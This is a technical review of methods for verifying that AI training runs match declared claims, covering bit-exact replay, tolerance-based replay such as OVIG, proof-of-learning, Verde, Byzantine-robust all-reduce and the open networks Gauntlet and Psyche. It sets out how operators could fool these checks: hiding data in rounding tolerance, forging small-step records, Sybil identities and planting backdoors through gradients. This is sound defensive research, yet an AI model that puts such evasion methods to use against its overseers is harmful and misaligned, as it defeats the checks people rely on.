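In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether ordinary inference software could give exactly repeatable results. It did for nearly all the models tested, provided the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips stayed the same. Batch size matters because the software uses different multiplication routines for different sizes.

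An operator can therefore record the chip model, the exact weights, how the model was split, the software versions and the batch size of each forward pass for a later replay. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chip models. In one test on part of the language model Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

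The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These are now rare in inference, but some common training routines use them in the backward pass. Cankaya limits the findings to inference and didn't test the backward pass or the all-reduce used in training.

Other researchers have made training repeatable too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training stack is fully deterministic, and describes replacing atomic additions with separate buffers that the chip adds in a fixed order. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) exactly reproduce the matrix multiplications from NVIDIA training runs on an ordinary processor. Their method covers arithmetic within a chip, but a gradient check also has to reproduce the sums between chips.

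The most direct evidence for multi-node training comes from *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), in which the company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on six nodes with eight H100 chips each. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single device, such as a consumer graphics card, and should get the same bits.

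To make this possible, they fixed the order of addition at every level. Each chip adds the gradients of its own mini-batches in order, and the chips in a node then combine their sums in a fixed order. The six nodes combine their sums in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, with extra transfers because six is not a power of two. The replay program runs each chip's work in turn and adds the results in the same order.

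Training ran about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch, even without the hashes. The gradient exchange was not the main cause, because the software was already 6.8 times slower on a single node. The fixed-order all-reduce took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard version on two nodes, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six. It would scale poorly to large clusters, because every node sends its whole buffer at each of log₂ N hops. With 1,024 nodes, each node would send ten times its buffer size, compared with about twice in a ring.

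Much of the slowdown may come from requiring identical results on different makes of chip. A verifier with matching hardware wouldn't need that. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own deterministic routines.

*CertiSum* (2026) avoids the dependence on order by confirming during training that matrix multiplications are exact. If nothing is rounded, the order of addition does not affect the result. For training in a four-bit number format, the method gives identical results on different hardware and with different ways of dividing the work. According to *CertiSum*, systems that instead fix the order produce the same result only if the replay keeps that order. The *CertiSum* method could therefore make replay much easier for a verifier whose facility is far smaller than the original cluster.

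Exact replay doesn't prove that the nodes exchanged gradients. If a single device can reproduce every hash from OPEN-1B, a single device could also have produced them originally, given enough time. To show that the exchange happened, the verifier needs a fragment of traffic captured between two nodes that matches one of the partial sums in the replay.

### Accepting a close match

Alternatively, the tap can keep the sampled numbers, as Cankaya suggests, so that the facility can accept a replay that comes close enough to them. This works with ordinary training software and doesn't slow the operator down. The verifier can set the tolerance by measuring how much honest reruns differ.

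Any tolerance leaves some room for hidden data. If the verifier ignores the last bit of each number in the 8-billion-parameter exchange, the operator could hide 8 billion bits, or 1 GB, in one copy of the gradient. That is enough for a four-bit gradient for a secret model with 2 billion parameters. The receiving worker would have to extract the hidden bits before adding its own numbers.

This matters less when the operator wants to prove that a declared exchange took place, because the visible numbers still have to be very close to the right gradient. It matters much more for the claim that no other exchange took place, and exact replay is the better way to check that claim because it would expose even a change in the last bit.

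### How many fragments to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that there are many more records than checks, and that every check of a false record exposes it. Cankaya gives these examples:

| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
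|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The verifier needs more checks if each one can miss a false record. If a check recognises a false record only half the time, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of detecting a 0.1% cheating rate, and the verifier needs about 6,000 to get back to 95%. False alarms can also be mistaken for cheating. If one honest record in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, 3,000 checks produce about three failures, as many as fully reliable checks would find if the operator cheated 0.1% of the time.

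Sampling is also likely to miss rare but important changes. OPEN-1B took about 85,000 training steps. If the operator had falsified just one, checking 3,000 random steps would have had only a 3.5% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, and they propose that many volunteers share the work of checking every step. Baker and colleagues raise a similar problem with records that join parts of different training runs. Only the joins are false, so random checks would probably miss them.

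The computing time needed to replay steps depends heavily on whether the auditor has each step's starting weights. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 could replay an OPEN-1B step in about 15 minutes. Replaying 3,000 steps would take 750 chip-hours, or just over 2% of the computing time used for the original run. But an auditor with only the published checkpoints would first have to replay the steps leading up to each chosen one. For 3,000 random steps, that comes to nearly three-quarters of the whole run. An operator could avoid this by keeping the weights and optimiser state from every step until the verifier has chosen which steps to check.

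### Comparing the workers' copies

A much simpler test can also find some errors. In ordinary data-parallel training, all workers should hold identical weights after each step, so each worker can hash its weights and the verifier can check that the hashes match without running any batches.

Rounding doesn't usually interfere with comparing workers' weights. In a ring all-reduce, one worker completes the sum for each chunk and the others copy it, so they all end up with the same bits, even if a later replay would produce different ones. If two workers have different weights after a declared exchange, at least one of them didn't apply the result correctly.

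In OPEN-1B, hashing added about six seconds to each step, roughly a fifth of the total, but Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of that by hashing on the AI chips. Hashing only once every 100 steps would also make the added time negligible.

The test needs some changes for other kinds of training. With full sharding, there may be no complete copies to compare, but nodes that hold the same slice can compare that slice. Workers using DiLoCo have different weights between exchanges, so the verifier has to compare their weights just after an exchange. In a system that tolerates lost packets, workers may receive slightly different totals, so their copies of the model could drift apart even if every worker is honest.

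A dishonest operator could calculate the hash once and report it for every worker. To detect this, the verifier could ask each node for randomly chosen parts of its weights and time the replies. Cankaya estimates that reading memory on another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for local memory, but knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish local from remote memory.

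Even if every node really holds the same weights, the nodes may not have exchanged gradients. One node could do all the training and send the new weights to the others. In the four-node example, the nodes could pass the 16 GB model along a chain, each sending at most 16 GB per step. A byte counter would show less than the 24 GB expected from a ring, but the operator could make up the difference with filler traffic. Matching hashes also wouldn't show which data the first node trained on, or whether the operator made an undeclared change to the weights before copying them.

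## Replaying training steps within a rounding tolerance

A verifier without network taps can check training by loading a checkpoint, repeating some steps and comparing the result with the operator's next checkpoint. Unless both sides fix the order of every addition, rounding makes the two results differ slightly, so the verifier needs a tolerance wide enough for honest differences but too narrow to hide cheating. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to set this tolerance for companies that pay a third party to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients, whereas the earlier methods it builds on mostly compared weights.

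### Proof-of-learning and its distance threshold

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, asked the operator to save the weights every k steps and record which data it used in between. The verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the k steps and measures the distance d between its own result, W′, and the operator's next saved weights, W. It accepts the steps if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

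The threshold δ has to be larger than the differences that honest replays produce, but well below the distance between two independently trained models. Such a threshold is easy to find for short replays. When Jia and colleagues replayed single steps of a small image classifier, the results differed by about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. When they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps, the difference grew to 95.5%, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one.

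To save computing time, the verifier checks only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, assuming that a forged record will contain at least one suspicious jump. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, defeated both the threshold and this selection rule. If a forged record moves in very small steps, the claimed and replayed changes are both smaller than δ, so the difference between them is also small, even if they point in different directions. Forging such records took almost no computation, and these records passed even when the verifier checked every step. An operator who knew that the verifier would check the five largest changes could also include five genuine large ones and forge the rest.

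Fang and colleagues found that scaling the tolerance to the size of each weight change stopped all the attacks known at the time. They couldn't show that this was the best possible rule, and they left finding the best one as an open problem.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks on the data. The first requires the operator to derive the random seed for training from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single example changes both. This makes it very hard to invent a dataset afterwards that leads to a chosen model.

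A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the second check tests whether this advantage appears at the right checkpoint. Running these checks on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the checks revealed invented checkpoints and skipped data. The checks couldn't reveal undeclared extra data, because the verifier wouldn't know which examples to test. To detect that, Choi and colleagues still rely on replay with a distance threshold, which they acknowledge would miss a modest amount of data added to a few parts of the run.

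### How OVIG works

In OVIG, the customer publishes the starting model, the data, the batch order and the optimiser settings before training begins. The operator trains the model, and a committee acts as the verifier. They divide the run into intervals of s steps, where s is the stride.

1. **Calibration.** The customer, or someone acting for it, trains honestly for a few intervals and replays them on several kinds of chip. For each number in the gradient, it records the largest difference between the original and any replay.
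2. **Boundary.** It sorts these differences and reads off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It does this for absolute differences and again for differences relative to the size of the gradient values. It then multiplies every percentile by a safety factor of three and publishes the results.
3. **Commitment.** The operator trains the model, saving the trainable parameters and any optimiser state at the end of each interval. Afterwards, it posts hashes of these saved states and the final model on a blockchain.
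4. **Selection.** A public random number, released only after the operator has posted the hashes, determines which intervals the committee will check.
5. **Replay.** The operator hands over the saved states from the start and end of each selected interval. Each committee member checks them against the hashes, loads the first state and repeats the s steps.
6. **Comparison.** The member now has two versions of the weights at the end of the interval, its own and the operator's. It runs the same batch through both and computes a gradient for each. It accepts the interval if the differences between the gradients stay within the boundary at all 23 percentiles, on both measures.
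7. **Settlement.** If a majority of the committee accepts every selected interval, the operator gets paid. Otherwise it loses the payment and some or all of a deposit.

The committee computes both gradients in the comparison after training, on its own chips, to measure how much the two sets of weights differ. The operator's workers exchanged neither of them during training, so OVIG tests checkpoints and needs no record of network traffic.

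### Why it compares gradients and percentiles

Su and colleagues give two reasons for comparing gradients. One is that optimisers often clip or scale down gradients before applying them, which can make a deviation hard to see in the weights. The other is that a gradient comparison takes account of how much a weight change affects training. If two sets of weights differ by a small amount e, their gradients differ by approximately

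H × e

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A weight change in a sharply curved direction produces a large gradient difference, while an equally large change in a flat direction produces a small one. An ordinary distance between weights treats both changes the same.

The first reason is less convincing for OVIG as designed. If the optimiser shrinks an error before it reaches the weights, gradients computed from those weights will reflect only the shrunken error. The second reason is stronger, but it also means that a weight change could go undetected if it hardly affects the gradient on the committee's test batch, which the operator knows in advance. Su and colleagues therefore claim to detect only deviations visible in the gradient.

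Percentiles help because a single distance can hide a large change to a few numbers. Suppose a gradient has 10,000 numbers, and honest replay changes each of them by one unit. The distance is then √(10,000 × 1²) = 100. An operator who changed 100 numbers by ten units each would produce the same distance, √(100 × 10²) = 100. But the largest difference would be ten units, above the three-unit limit at the 100th percentile.

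### Tests on honest and dishonest runs

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). They calibrated it on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, ranging from gaming cards to data-centre chips. All the machines had the same type of main processor. Most tests covered only part of each model, such as 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion parameters.

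Even without the safety factor, a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Su and colleagues then restored the safety factor and reused boundaries after changing the dataset, the text length, the trained layers or the verifier's chip. The false rejection rate averaged 0.055% and was highest, at 1.1%, when they calibrated on maths problems and then trained on general instructions. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly fail about 24% of honest runs, because a single rejection fails the whole run. A verifier would be wise to recalibrate for each new dataset.

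For the attack tests, they built records of 1,000 intervals, tampered with 200 chosen at random and checked all 1,000. They used strides from 1 to 4,000 steps and four kinds of cheating. In two of these, the operator secretly used lower-precision arithmetic or slightly altered the input data, in some cases by changing a single token. The other two resemble a missed synchronisation:

- **Dropped microbatches.** The operator declared a batch made up of ten smaller microbatches but used only nine. The same thing would happen if ten workers each processed one microbatch and one worker's gradient never reached the others.
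- **Stale updates.** The operator calculated the weights at the end of an interval using a gradient from an earlier step. A worker would do something similar if it didn't wait for the latest exchange and applied the previous result again.

OVIG rejected every tampered interval, giving an attack success rate of 0%, and rejected no honest ones. The table shows by what factor gradient differences typically exceeded the boundary at a stride of one step.

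| Model | Dropped microbatch | Stale update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39,000 | 300,000 |
| BERT-large | 22,000 | 64,000 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,300 | 8,300 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 180,000 | 2.4 million |

A complete failure to synchronise would probably be even more obvious, because each of the ten workers would apply a gradient from one microbatch instead of ten. However, Su and colleagues created these faults by changing the operator's calculation, and report no multi-node training run. Their calibration covered different chips, but not different all-reduce methods or numbers of workers, which also change the order of addition. The large margins suggest that the boundary could be widened to allow for these differences, though lost packets would be harder to accommodate.

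In the fifth attack, the operator knew the boundary and added a second gradient to the normal one, designed to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The operator made the second gradient as large as possible without failing the check. For each model, Su and colleagues chose 100 targets where the right answer was only slightly ahead of the wrong one. Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the targets for Qwen3-4B and all of them for the two classifiers, but it never succeeded with OVIG.

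They also tested the older methods against this attack on Qwen3-4B. With the memorisation test from proof-of-training-data, 86% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as with no check, although the comparison left out the replay step that Choi and colleagues recommend for suspicious segments. A proof-of-learning distance threshold stopped every attack at a stride of one step, but 31% succeeded at 400 steps and 100% at 2,000. The threshold has to grow with the stride to allow for rounding differences in honest training, which also lets the attacker deviate further without being detected. OVIG still stopped every attack at 2,000 steps.

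### Costs and conditions

With a longer stride, the operator stores less data. For a run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million parameters, saving every step would mean storing 1,000,001 states, or about 100 TB. A stride of 2,000 reduces this to 501 states, or about 50 GB, which is 1,996 times less. Few operators would save every step anyway, so the more useful result is that OVIG remained reliable with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart.

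These files are small because the example trains few parameters and uses plain SGD, which stores no extra optimiser state here. Adam, a common alternative, stores two additional numbers per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained in full with Adam, each saved state would take about 96 GB at four bytes per number, and 501 of them would take about 48 TB.

Su and colleagues estimate that a five-member committee checking 5% of the intervals would add 14.3% to the computation needed for training, excluding calibration. This seems low, because five members each replaying 5% of the steps would together repeat a quarter as many steps as the original run. The estimate can only be right if a replayed step takes much less time than a training step.

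At this audit rate, a single falsified interval has a 5% chance of being selected. OVIG makes up for this with the deposit, which would need to be about $493 in the example. That amount might deter a commercial cloud provider, but it would be trivial to a government seeking a strategic advantage.

The committee also needs an honest majority. If two rival states each appointed two of the five members, the fifth could decide every disputed case. All members see the data and weights they check, so rivals would need something like the sealed facility described earlier.

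Su and colleagues designed OVIG for post-training on a dataset fixed in advance, and they didn't test it on pretraining a large language model. OVIG would be difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state, which for Adam includes running averages of past gradients that influence later updates. If an operator tampered with those averages, a replay that started from them would reproduce the altered training. The protocol does check the optimiser state at the end of an audited interval, but the cost estimates and the tests of reused boundaries all used plain SGD.

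### Resolving a dispute

When OVIG's committee disagrees with the operator, a vote decides who is right. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a procedure that needs only one honest participant. Two or more operators do the same training job independently. If their results differ, a referee finds the exact point where they diverged:

1. Each operator sends hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that doesn't match.
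2. The operators rerun the part of the training just before that point and send hashes of more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until the referee has found the first step on which they disagree.
3. They then send hashes for every operation within that step, such as individual matrix multiplications.
4. The referee checks the first operation on which they differ, recalculating it if necessary, and rejects the operator that got it wrong.

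With 20 checkpoints at each level, the operators repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee does much less work, because recalculating one operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But the method at least doubles the cost of training, because a second operator has to do the whole training run. For a frontier run, that would usually be unaffordable.

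Verde also requires honest operators to produce exactly the same bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of arithmetic on different GPUs. It made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 67% slower on an A100 and almost five times as slow on an older T4. The software worked only with one GPU per operator, and they left all-reduce to future work. Gensyn's later OPEN-1B run fixed the order of addition between nodes as well.

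### One node or four

None of these replay methods can show that separate machines took part. As with OPEN-1B, a single node with enough memory could process every worker's share of the batch in turn, and its checkpoints would pass every replay even though no gradient had crossed the network.

Timing could provide some additional evidence. If a step takes 10 seconds on four nodes and 40 seconds on one, an operator that commits to a new checkpoint every 10 seconds appears to be using four nodes' worth of computing power, though it could have trained the model earlier and released the hashes on schedule. To prevent this, the verifier could publish a new random number each day and require the operator to use it to choose that day's batches. The operator would then have to do the work at the stated pace, but could still use machines other than the ones it declared.

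Replay also can't reveal a training run that the operator never reported. Baker and colleagues therefore combine it with power meters and other sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all of a data centre's computation, although a small undeclared job could still fit within the margin of error. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool partial replays.

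Jia and colleagues suggested applying proof-of-learning to distributed training by having each worker keep its own record for the model's owner to check. This would link each contribution to a particular batch of data. But one machine could still do the work of several supposed workers and keep a valid record for each.

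## Catching dishonest workers in open training networks

In an open training network, the workers communicate over the internet and belong to different people, who may know nothing about one another. Some owners volunteer their machines, while others earn cryptocurrency. Any of them could damage the model by sending a bad gradient, or collect a reward without doing the work, so these networks check gradient exchanges during training. Researchers call a worker that departs from the agreed procedure, deliberately or through a fault, a Byzantine worker.

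Many earlier defences sent every gradient through a central server that all the workers had to trust. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) designed an all-reduce that doesn't need one. They assume that fewer than half of the workers are dishonest and that every worker has access to all the training data. The dishonest workers can collude and can know almost everything about the honest ones except their private keys and the random numbers they haven't revealed.

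### An all-reduce that peers can check

The method builds on butterfly all-reduce, in which each peer combines one slice of the gradient for everyone. With four peers and a 16 GB gradient, each peer sends a different 4 GB slice to each of the other three, then sends all three its own finished slice. Each peer sends 24 GB in total, the same as in a ring. Unlike in a ring, peers don't pass along partial sums, so a peer that receives a bad slice can identify which peer produced it.

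One training step works as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient from a batch of data that a public random seed determines.
2. It cuts the gradient into one slice per peer and publishes a signed hash of every slice.
3. It sends each slice to the peer responsible for it, which checks the slice against the hash.
4. Each peer combines the slices it has received, using a robust average, and publishes a hash of the result.
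5. It sends the result to all the others, who check it against that hash. Every peer now has the whole combined gradient and updates its model.
6. The peers jointly generate a random number. They use it to test the averages, choose validators and set the seeds for the next batches.
7. Each validator recomputes another peer's gradient and compares the hashes.

A peer can't adjust its gradients after seeing the others', because the hashes come first. It can't pick a convenient batch either, because its next seed is a hash of the shared random number and its own identity number. Anyone with the data and the current model can repeat the peer's calculation.

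To generate the random number, each peer picks a random string and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are published, the peers reveal their strings and combine them with XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. One honest peer is enough to make the result unpredictable before the strings are revealed. But the last peer to reveal could work out the result early and withhold its string to force a new draw, so the others ban any peer that fails to reveal and start again without it.

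All these extra messages are hashes and single numbers, so they take up no more space for a large model than for a small one.

### Limiting each peer's influence

One peer can shift an ordinary average as far as it likes. If nine peers send the value 1 for some entry in the gradient and a tenth sends 1,000, the average is 100.9. Gorbunov and colleagues instead use CenteredClip, a method from earlier research, which finds the v that satisfies

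Σ (gᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖) = 0

Here gᵢ is the slice from peer i, and ‖gᵢ − v‖ is its distance from v. A slice within τ of v counts in full, and one further away affects v only as much as it would at distance τ. With τ = 1, the ten peers in the example get v = 1.11, and would get the same value if the tenth had sent a million. A small τ makes v behave more like a median, and a large one more like an ordinary average.

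The peer that calculates the average may be dishonest. The other peers can check the average without each receiving every slice, which would multiply the traffic. They use the shared random number to choose a random direction, z. Each peer then calculates its own term in the sum above and publishes a single number, which measures how far that term points along z. If the average is correct, the published numbers add up to zero. The peer that calculated the average published a hash of it before anyone knew z, so it couldn't have chosen an error that wouldn't show up along z. Accomplices could publish false numbers to bring the total back to zero, but a validator who recomputed an accomplice's gradient would notice.

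### Random checks and bans

Robust averaging limits the damage from one step, but attackers could still push the model a little in the same direction at every step. Validators try to catch them. If a validator finds a mismatch, it accuses the peer it checked, and everyone else repeats the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation was right and the accuser if it was wrong.

Some offences, such as failing to send a slice to one particular peer, leave no public evidence. The victim can have the offender removed, but only by leaving too. Each time this happens, the network therefore loses at least one dishonest peer and at most one honest one. If 7 of 16 peers are dishonest, at most 6 of the remaining 14 will be, a slightly smaller share.

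With 16 peers, seven of them attacking, and one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks an attacker is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26%. If a peer sends one false gradient and then behaves well, the chance that an honest validator checks it on that step is 9/16 × 1/15, or just under 4%. For an isolated attack like this, the network depends mostly on CenteredClip to keep the damage small.

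Validators compare hashes, so peers in a network of mixed hardware could ban honest members over rounding differences. In the language experiment described below, every machine had the same type of chip.

### Tests with almost half the peers attacking

The earliest of these experiments trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 16 peers. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them. Gorbunov and colleagues tried six kinds of attack:

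- reversed gradients, multiplied by 1,000
- very large gradients that all pointed in the same random direction
- gradients computed from deliberately mislabelled pictures
- genuine gradients that were 1,000 steps old
- the honest peers' average, multiplied by a small negative number
- small coordinated shifts that stayed within the normal spread of honest gradients.

With strong clipping, one validator was enough to recover from every attack except the last, which needed two. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, and the model soon regained its earlier accuracy. The older defences failed against most attacks, even though they had a trusted server. Two validators out of 16 use an eighth of the network's computing power. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%.

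The language experiment trained ALBERT-large on 16 machines, again with seven attackers. The attacks set training back, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to reach the same point from scratch. In a test with 64 machines, 31 attackers and four validators, the peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss caught up with that of an attack-free run after about 150 steps. That test covered only two attacks, with one run each. Even on ordinary processors, robust averaging added less than 4% to the time per step.

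These results are fairly strong evidence that the method can handle persistent attackers. But ALBERT-large has only about 18 million parameters, and the attackers followed the researchers' scripts. An attacker who mostly behaved well and waited for a valuable opportunity would be harder to catch.

### One person posing as many peers

Requiring an honest majority doesn't help much if one person can register a hundred times (a Sybil attack). Gorbunov and colleagues propose putting new peers on probation. A newcomer computes gradients as usual, but the other peers don't use them, and it can't combine slices or act as a validator. It becomes a full member once randomly chosen validators have approved T of its gradients, but it is banned if it fails a single check.

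Suppose an attacker with one chip divides its time equally between two identities and submits random numbers whenever it has no real gradient. Each check then has a 50% chance of exposing the identity it tests. With T = 10, each identity has about a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a full member, while a single identity that did all its work would be certain to become one. The attacker therefore does best by running only as many identities as its computing power can support.

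Gorbunov and colleagues call this a heuristic, and their proven guarantees cover only a fixed group of peers. It also requires honest peers to hold somewhat more than half of the total computing power. The probation tests only whether a peer can do the work, so a company with 100 chips could earn 100 identities without cheating.

### Scoring updates in Gauntlet

Exchanging full gradients at every step is impractical for large models on ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train that way. The large open runs therefore send compressed updates, and in several of them each peer trains alone for many steps before sending one, as in DiLoCo.

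Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain, judges these updates with a system called Gauntlet. Verde and similar methods check that a worker did exactly the prescribed calculation, but Gauntlet checks whether its update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define a peer's score on some data D as

L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

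where θ is the current model, Δ is the peer's update, β is a small step size and L is the loss. The score is positive if the update lowers the loss.

That score alone wouldn't stop a peer from copying someone else's update, or from registering twice and submitting the same update under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own data in every round. A validator calculates the score on the peer's assigned data and again on other data chosen at random. A model should do best on text it has just seen, as in the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, so an honest peer should score higher on its assigned data.

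Suppose the loss is 3.000 before the update, and the update lowers it to 2.990 on the assigned text and 2.993 on other text. The scores are 0.010 and 0.007. The score on the assigned text is higher, so the peer gets a plus for that round. A copied update has no connection to the copier's own data, so over many rounds the copier will get about as many minuses as pluses. The validator keeps a running average of these signs and multiplies it by a rating based on how the peer's scores compare with other peers'. A copier's average stays close to zero, so its total score does too.

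The validator also tests a larger number of peers in ways that take less compute. These tests check that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and that a few of the peer's parameters nearly match the validator's own. Each time a peer fails, its running average drops by a quarter.

Payments rise with the square of the score, which discourages people from splitting their machines among many identities. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, one peer with ten chips would earn 100 units (10²), while ten peers with one chip each would earn 10 units in total.

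In the first run, Gauntlet trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, combining the updates of the 15 best peers in each round. The model performed about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally. But they could only estimate that it had learned from 100 to 200 billion tokens, because peers could use more data than the standard script called for and could earn more by doing so. Gauntlet is therefore a poor way to check that training matches what was declared, since it can reward a peer for training on undeclared text.

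Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update might do damage before the peer's score falls. A backdoor that hardly changed the loss on ordinary text could be especially hard to detect. To limit the harm from any one peer, they scale all updates to the same size before combining them.

### The largest open runs

In Gauntlet's largest documented test, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with peers that anyone could register. Each peer needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Peers trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, compares the model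 to one from 2023 or 2024.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the network used 16.9 of them. Gauntlet filtered out submissions that seemed poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, but the Covenant-72B paper doesn't report how many. The network used at most 20 updates per round and kept spare peers to replace any that dropped out, so the difference of 7.5 isn't a measure of cheating.

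At least 70 peer identities contributed over the whole run. In the Covenant-72B paper, Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change hands. But one person can hold several identities, so the true number could be lower.

Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a newer run at the 100-billion-parameter scale. It criticises Covenant-72B for requiring hardware that costs about $50 an hour per peer, which almost nobody can afford. This cost could also weaken security, since an honest majority is harder to count on when only a few organisations can join.

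Control of the network is also in dispute. Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the company's allegation that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, also a co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, retained authority over the network. Steeves denied that he could suspend token payments or that he had forced the company out, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger run on the same part of the network.

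Gauntlet was partly centralised from the start. In the version that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the most tokens staked chose the official checkpoints and the list of peers whose updates counted.

### Witnesses in Psyche

Psyche, a training network from the AI developer Nous Research, uses some peers as witnesses. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that a coordinator program on the Solana blockchain issues a random seed that determines the training data for each step. The peers compute their updates, announce them with a hash and download one another's results. Witnesses, also chosen using the coordinator's random numbers, then report which results the peers have shared. If too few witnesses report, training pauses.

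Witnesses use Bloom filters to keep their reports short. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a result, the witness runs several hash functions on it, each of which points to one bit, and sets those bits to 1. Anyone can later check for a result by repeating the hashes. If any of its bits is still 0, the witness didn't record it. If they are all 1, the witness probably did, although other results may have set the same bits by chance. With 1,000 bits, 100 recorded results and seven hash functions, an unrecorded result would appear recorded about 0.8% of the time.

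A witness report is therefore evidence that results reached other peers (the traffic claim), but little evidence that those results came from honest training. To check the training, LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* says that selected peers should recompute one another's work. Nous Research has a theoretical model for this, but says a practical version "is still an open problem".

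Rounding is part of the difficulty, and Psyche's compression adds to it. Each peer sends only the largest components of its update, and which components are largest depends partly on its own copy of the model, which differs slightly from the others. Two honest peers with the same data may therefore send slightly different lists of positions. If each sends 64 positions and 60 of them match, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared positions by the number of distinct positions across both lists, is 60/68, or 88%.

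Nous Research combines this index with two other measures, because an attacker could manipulate any one of them. An attacker could still try to steer the model gradually with changes small enough to pass, as with any check that allows some tolerance. Nobody yet knows how much influence this would give, and Nous Research says experiments are needed to find out.

Psyche's 40-billion-parameter run, Consilience, admitted only approved participants, according to the Covenant-72B paper. So did INTELLECT-1. Approval makes cheating less likely, so neither run was much of a test of how well a network can detect it.

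### When one operator owns every peer

The method of Gorbunov and colleagues could suit several rival companies training a model together, each on its own machines. But when one company or government owns all the peers, it can program them to approve one another's gradients and program the witnesses to report exchanges that never happened. Bans and mutual removals achieve nothing, because the operator has no reason to use them. Robust averaging doesn't help either, since it follows the majority, which the operator controls. The operator could also pass the probation test for every identity by doing the required computation.

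Commitments and random recomputation can both still be used, but the verifier has to take the place of the other peers by holding the hashes itself and arranging the recomputation in a sealed facility, as in the commit-then-challenge designs described earlier.

The shared random number needs a similar change. An operator that supplied every string could choose the result, and therefore the batches and validators. If the verifier adds its own string and reveals it only after the operator has committed to the others, the operator cannot predict or control the result. The verifier would have to treat any refusal to reveal a string as a failed check, or the operator could keep asking for new draws until it got a result it liked.

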